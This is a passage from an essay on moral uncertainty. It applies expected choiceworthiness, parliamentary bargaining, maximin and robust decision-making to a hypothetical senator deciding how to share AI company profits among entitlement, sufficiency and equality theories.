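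The theories themselves may not provide a common scale for comparing their values. MacAskill and colleagues try to match utilitarianism with prioritarianism by assuming that both put the same value on saving a particular life, but the resulting conversion rate depends on whose life is chosen. Suppose that the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length, and that a drug would give someone nine more years. If she is 16, the drug adds √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian scale and 9 on the utilitarian one, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian units. If she is 64, the drug adds √73 − √64, or about 0.54, on the prioritarian scale and still 9 on the utilitarian one, so one prioritarian unit equals more than sixteen utilitarian units.

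Two moral theories are easy to compare if they disagree only about whose interests count, because it is natural to assume that both place the same value on helping the people they both count. A senator might be 90% sure that her country owes a decent minimum only to its own people, and 10% sure that it owes one to everybody. Lifting an American out of poverty is worth one point under both views, while lifting a foreigner out is worth one point only under the second. If the money that would lift one American out of poverty could lift more than ten people in Malawi, her expected score is higher when she sends it abroad, though most senators would be alarmed that a 10% doubt could lead to this.

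MacAskill and colleagues note that some credible theories give extra weight to people close to the decision-maker, and hardly any give extra weight to strangers. So even someone who leans towards impartiality should favour her family slightly, and a senator could argue the same way for favouring her compatriots. MacAskill and colleagues also argue for giving extra weight to the worse off, since some theories do so and no reasonable theory favours the better off. This is a good reason to direct payments from an existing fund to poor people. It is a weaker reason for the tax that created the fund, because entitlement theorists object to the tax itself, whoever benefits.

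When two theories have no common scale, MacAskill and colleagues would give them equal influence by rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. In the senator's case the floor still wins, and multiplying the entitlement scores has no effect, because the rescaling cancels it. But the result can depend on options that nobody wants. For example, a fourth policy might let a corrupt official confiscate the AI companies and keep them, scoring −50 under entitlement and 0 under the other two theories. Rescaling then shrinks the differences between the original policies under entitlement, so that theory loses most of its influence over the choice between them, and full equalising overtakes the floor.

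The senator could prevent this by measuring the spread over every decision she might face, or by excluding any option that is worse than another option under at least one theory and better under none. The second method would exclude the confiscation, which is worse than no transfer under entitlement and equally bad under the other two theories.

A theory can also dominate the decision because the values it assigns are so large. If the senator has a 1% credence in a view on which any compulsory tax is infinitely wrong, then no tax can have a good expected score, however many lives it saves. She should presumably also have a small credence in the view that letting people starve is infinitely wrong, and then the expected scores are undefined. MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, since someone might think there is a tiny chance of an infinitely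 good heaven, and that whatever solves the factual problem will probably solve the moral one. They admit that no wholly satisfactory solution exists yet.

### Letting the theories negotiate

The parliamentary model replaces the average with an imaginary assembly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) trace it to Nick Bostrom and others in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory has delegates in proportion to the senator's credence in it, so entitlement has 40, sufficiency 30 and equality 30. The floor policy would beat no transfer by 60 votes to 40. It would also beat full equalising by 70 to 30, because the entitlement delegates would vote for the policy they consider less bad. These votes depend only on the order in which each delegation ranks the policies, so the number of points a libertarian assigns to theft doesn't affect them.

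If one theory had a majority of the delegates, however, it would win every vote, and the model would reduce to the favourite-theory rule. Bostrom proposes that the delegates negotiate as if each policy's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote. The majority would then believe it might lose, so it would have a reason to give way on issues it cared little about in return for support on those it cared about more.

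In a 2019 draft of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt make the negotiation exact by borrowing a formula from the mathematician John Nash. For each policy, take how much each theory would gain compared with what happens if the talks fail, raise each gain to the power of the senator's credence, and multiply the results. If the outcome of failure is the worst score on the table for each theory, which is 0, the floor gets

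6^0.4 × 10^0.3 × 6^0.3 ≈ 7.0,

and the other two policies get 0, since each leaves at least one theory with no gain. Multiplying the entitlement scores by ten would raise every policy's result by the same factor, so the winner would stay the same. The formula therefore needs no common scale.

The bargaining approach needs an answer to what happens if the talks fail. If AI companies would keep their profits until someone passes a law, the floor would lower entitlement's score from 10 to 6, so its representative would refuse and nothing would change. If the gains instead belong equally to everyone until people agree otherwise, equality's representative has nothing to gain from a deal, and full equalising prevails. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if theories failed to agree, since the negotiation is a metaphor. They suggest, among other options,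 picking a theory at random, with chances equal to the credences. The floor would score higher than that lottery under all three theories, but followers of Nozick and of Rawls would have no reason to accept the lottery as the right starting point.

The formula has another fault, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate with a man dividing a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare. It supports splitting the money, as many people would, but it equally supports tossing a coin and giving everything to one cause, which would satisfy few people who want to hedge.

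The result also depends on how many decisions the senator takes at once. Suppose that, under one theory, sharing the gains with poor countries matters enormously and the choice between taxing companies and taxing consumers hardly matters, while under a second theory the reverse is true, and the two theories disagree on both questions. If she has equal credence in each theory and considers each question alone, the formula may have her toss a coin for each. If she considers the questions together, she can follow each theory on the question that matters most under that theory. That is the better result, but nobody can consider every decision together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness in the draft, but in the published paper they call it an open question which approach is better.

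A cruder method is to divide the money among the theories. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explores giving each theory's representative a share of a person's resources in proportion to that person's credence in the theory, then letting the representatives bargain with each other. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* describes a woman who would give 60% of her charitable donations to global health because she has 60% credence in the theory that favours it.

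If the AI companies earned $5 trillion a year, the senator could leave $2 trillion with the owners, spend $1.5 trillion on a floor for the poorest billion people, and share $1.5 trillion equally among everybody. In a world of 10 billion people, each of the poorest billion would get $1,500 from the floor, and everybody would get another $150. But the senator would be dividing other people's earnings, while the woman is dividing her own. A follower of Nozick would say that the senator had already rejected his theory by treating the whole $5 trillion as available to divide.

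### Planning for the worst, or for several futures

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Across the three theories, the lowest score is 0 for no transfer, 6 for the floor and 0 for full equalising, so maximin favours the floor. It ignores credences, which helps someone who can't put numbers on her doubts. But a theory she gives a one-in-a-million chance of being true counts as much as one she nearly believes.

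Maximin also requires more comparison between the theories' scores than the expected score does. Adding 10 to every entitlement score raises all three expected scores by 4 and leaves their order unchanged, but the policies' lowest scores become 0, 6 and 8, so maximin switches to full equalising. To use maximin, the senator would therefore have to know how good no transfer is under entitlement compared with how good the floor is under equality, not just how much better one policy is than another under each theory.

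People apply maximin more often to uncertainty about facts than to uncertainty about moral theories. Harsanyi objected that someone who followed it in ordinary life could never cross a road, because the worst possible result is always death. Maximin makes more sense when the worst case is plausible and very bad, and when avoiding it means giving up little.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed a less extreme method called robust decision-making for cases of deep uncertainty. Analysts run each policy through many possible futures, look for the conditions under which it fails badly, and try to redesign it so that it fails less. They want a policy that does reasonably well across most futures, even if it isn't the best in any.

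Suppose the senator has settled on sufficiency and is choosing between three plans. She could create no programme, pay a permanent dividend, or pass a law now that starts payments automatically if workers' income falls. The plans' scores are again invented. A plan's regret in a given future is the gap between its score and the best possible score in that future.

| Plan | Wages rise | Wages hold steady | Wages collapse | Largest regret |
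|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 10 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Permanent dividend | 5 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Automatic payment | 9 | 7 | 8 | 2 |

The automatic payment is never the best plan, but its regret is never more than 2. She doesn't need precise probabilities to choose it. If she thinks the chance that wages rise is between one third and two thirds, the automatic payment has the highest expected score however she divides the remaining chance between the other two futures. Two senators who disagree about the economy could both vote for it if both their estimates fall inside that range.

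Its weakness is the trigger. Friedman warned against assuming that a government can correct its mistakes quickly, because it takes time to notice a problem, time to act, and time for the action to work. He quoted the monthly letters of the National City Bank, one of the best-informed observers of American business in 1920. Business activity peaked that January, but in June the bank thought it would be a mistake to expect immediate large-scale deflation. It didn't recognise a serious recession until November, when one of the sharpest contractions on record was almost half over.

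A law that Congress passes beforehand removes the delay in acting, but someone still has to choose the right statistic to trigger it. A trigger tied to total labour income would never go off in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, because other workers' gains offset the heavy losses of office workers.

### What it is worth to be able to change course

People who expect to learn more have a reason to prefer policies they can change. MacAskill and colleagues calculate how much moral knowledge would be worth to the head of a charitable foundation who has $10 million to give. For every $100, she can give someone a year of healthy life by preventing malaria, or free 3,800 hens from cages for a year. She is 99% sure that freeing hens has no value, and thinks there is a 1% chance that freeing one for a year is worth a hundredth of a healthy year. On those figures she should fund malaria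 prevention. But if the 1% view is correct, freeing hens would achieve the equivalent of 3.7 million more healthy years than preventing malaria. Because she gives that view a 1% chance, learning whether it is correct has an expected value of 37,000 healthy years. At $100 each, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million to find out.

The senator can also calculate what it would be worth to know which of her three theories is true. If she knew, she could choose the policy that scores 10 under that theory. Her best policy now has an expected score of 7.2, so knowing would be worth 2.8 points. This gives her a reason to pass a floor that later legislators can easily raise, lower or abolish. The case for a long reflection extends this reasoning to decisions that might otherwise last for ever.

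However, a law that is easy to improve is also easy to repeal. Suppose the senator compares a permanent floor with one that Congress can change after ten years. She fears that by then the owners of AI might be strong enough to get the changeable floor repealed, which would bring back no transfer, an option that scores 4 in expectation. If she were certain to know the true theory in ten years, the changeable floor would be better unless the chance of repeal was more than about 47%. If she had only a one-in-ten chance of finding out, a repeal risk of just over 8% would make the permanent floor better.

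Philosophers have studied these theories for decades without settling on one, so the lower chance looks more realistic. This strengthens the case for making public ownership hard to undo while leaving the payments open to revision.

### Whether the dispute comes back

The senator now has several rules and no agreed way to choose between them. She could look for a rule for choosing, but she might be unsure of that too. Refusing to have one doesn't help, since "deal with it however you see fit" is also a rule. MacAskill and colleagues answer that she should keep moving to higher-level rules until she reaches a level where she has no doubts, and act on the rule she finds there. They think nearly everyone reaches such a level, but concede that a person who was uncertain at every level would get no answer.

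The scores also depend on disputed moral views. Most of the methods favoured the floor partly because it scored 6 under entitlement. A libertarian who thought the wrong of taxation grew with the amount taken might give a small floor a 9. One who thought any redistributive tax was theft might give it 0, the same as full equalising. The floor's expected score would then fall to 4.8, and full equalising would win with 5.4. The stricter form of libertarianism would therefore lead to the heavier tax, because scoring both taxes at 0 doesn't help to choose between them.

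The rules aren't neutral either. Nozick thought of rights as limits on what anyone may do, so he would reject a method that weighs a violation of rights against other people's hunger and takes an average. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge that both their approach and expected choiceworthiness assume every theory handles risk by averaging, and that they don't know how to include a theory that uses maximin instead. The senator may still think a rule that makes her state her assumptions is better than a hunch. But she can't tell a libertarian colleague that the rule has settled their argument, because he has as much reason to dispute the rule as the policy.

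### One doubtful person and many confident ones

So far we have considered one senator who is unsure which theory is right. The same methods may seem to apply to a country in which 40% of voters believe in entitlement, 30% in sufficiency and 30% in equality. Some of them come from the study of groups, since economists invented bargaining theory to study bargaining between people, and MacAskill and colleagues borrow freely from the study of voting.

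But a credence of 0.4 is one person's judgement of how likely a view is to be true, while a 40% share of the voters measures how popular it is. Someone who thinks that most voters are wrong about justice needn't raise her credence in their view to match its popularity. MacAskill and colleagues say, about giving theories an equal say, that people can be treated unfairly but theories cannot. The senator wrongs nobody if she decides that entitlement is false and drops it from her calculations, but a government that stops counting the votes of people who believe in entitlement wrongs millions of them.

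Failed talks also have real consequences when citizens, rather than moral theories, do the bargaining. If citizens can't agree on how to share the gains, the owners of AI companies keep them. The bargaining formula then predicts a settlement in the owners' favour, or none, whatever the merits of their case. A fair-minded person weighing moral theories could start from a neutral point, but when a start-up's investors bargain with the people it has put out of work, the investors already have the money. So a compromise that looks reasonable when one person weighs the arguments can become unreasonable when the parties negotiate it.

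The two kinds of disagreement can also produce different laws. Suppose 40 of a hundred senators are certain of entitlement, 30 of sufficiency and 30 of equality, and each votes once for a favourite policy. The policy of no transfer wins with 40 votes. If all hundred are instead uncertain, with credences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 in the same theories, and vote by expected score, they choose the floor unanimously, even though each theory has the same total weight as before.

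This is the best practical argument for admitting moral uncertainty, but politicians would find it hard to act on. A senator who says she is only 40% sure of her position invites the others to ask for concessions, while one who claims certainty gives up nothing. Each senator would do better by hiding her doubts, even though they might all prefer the law they would pass if everyone admitted theirs.
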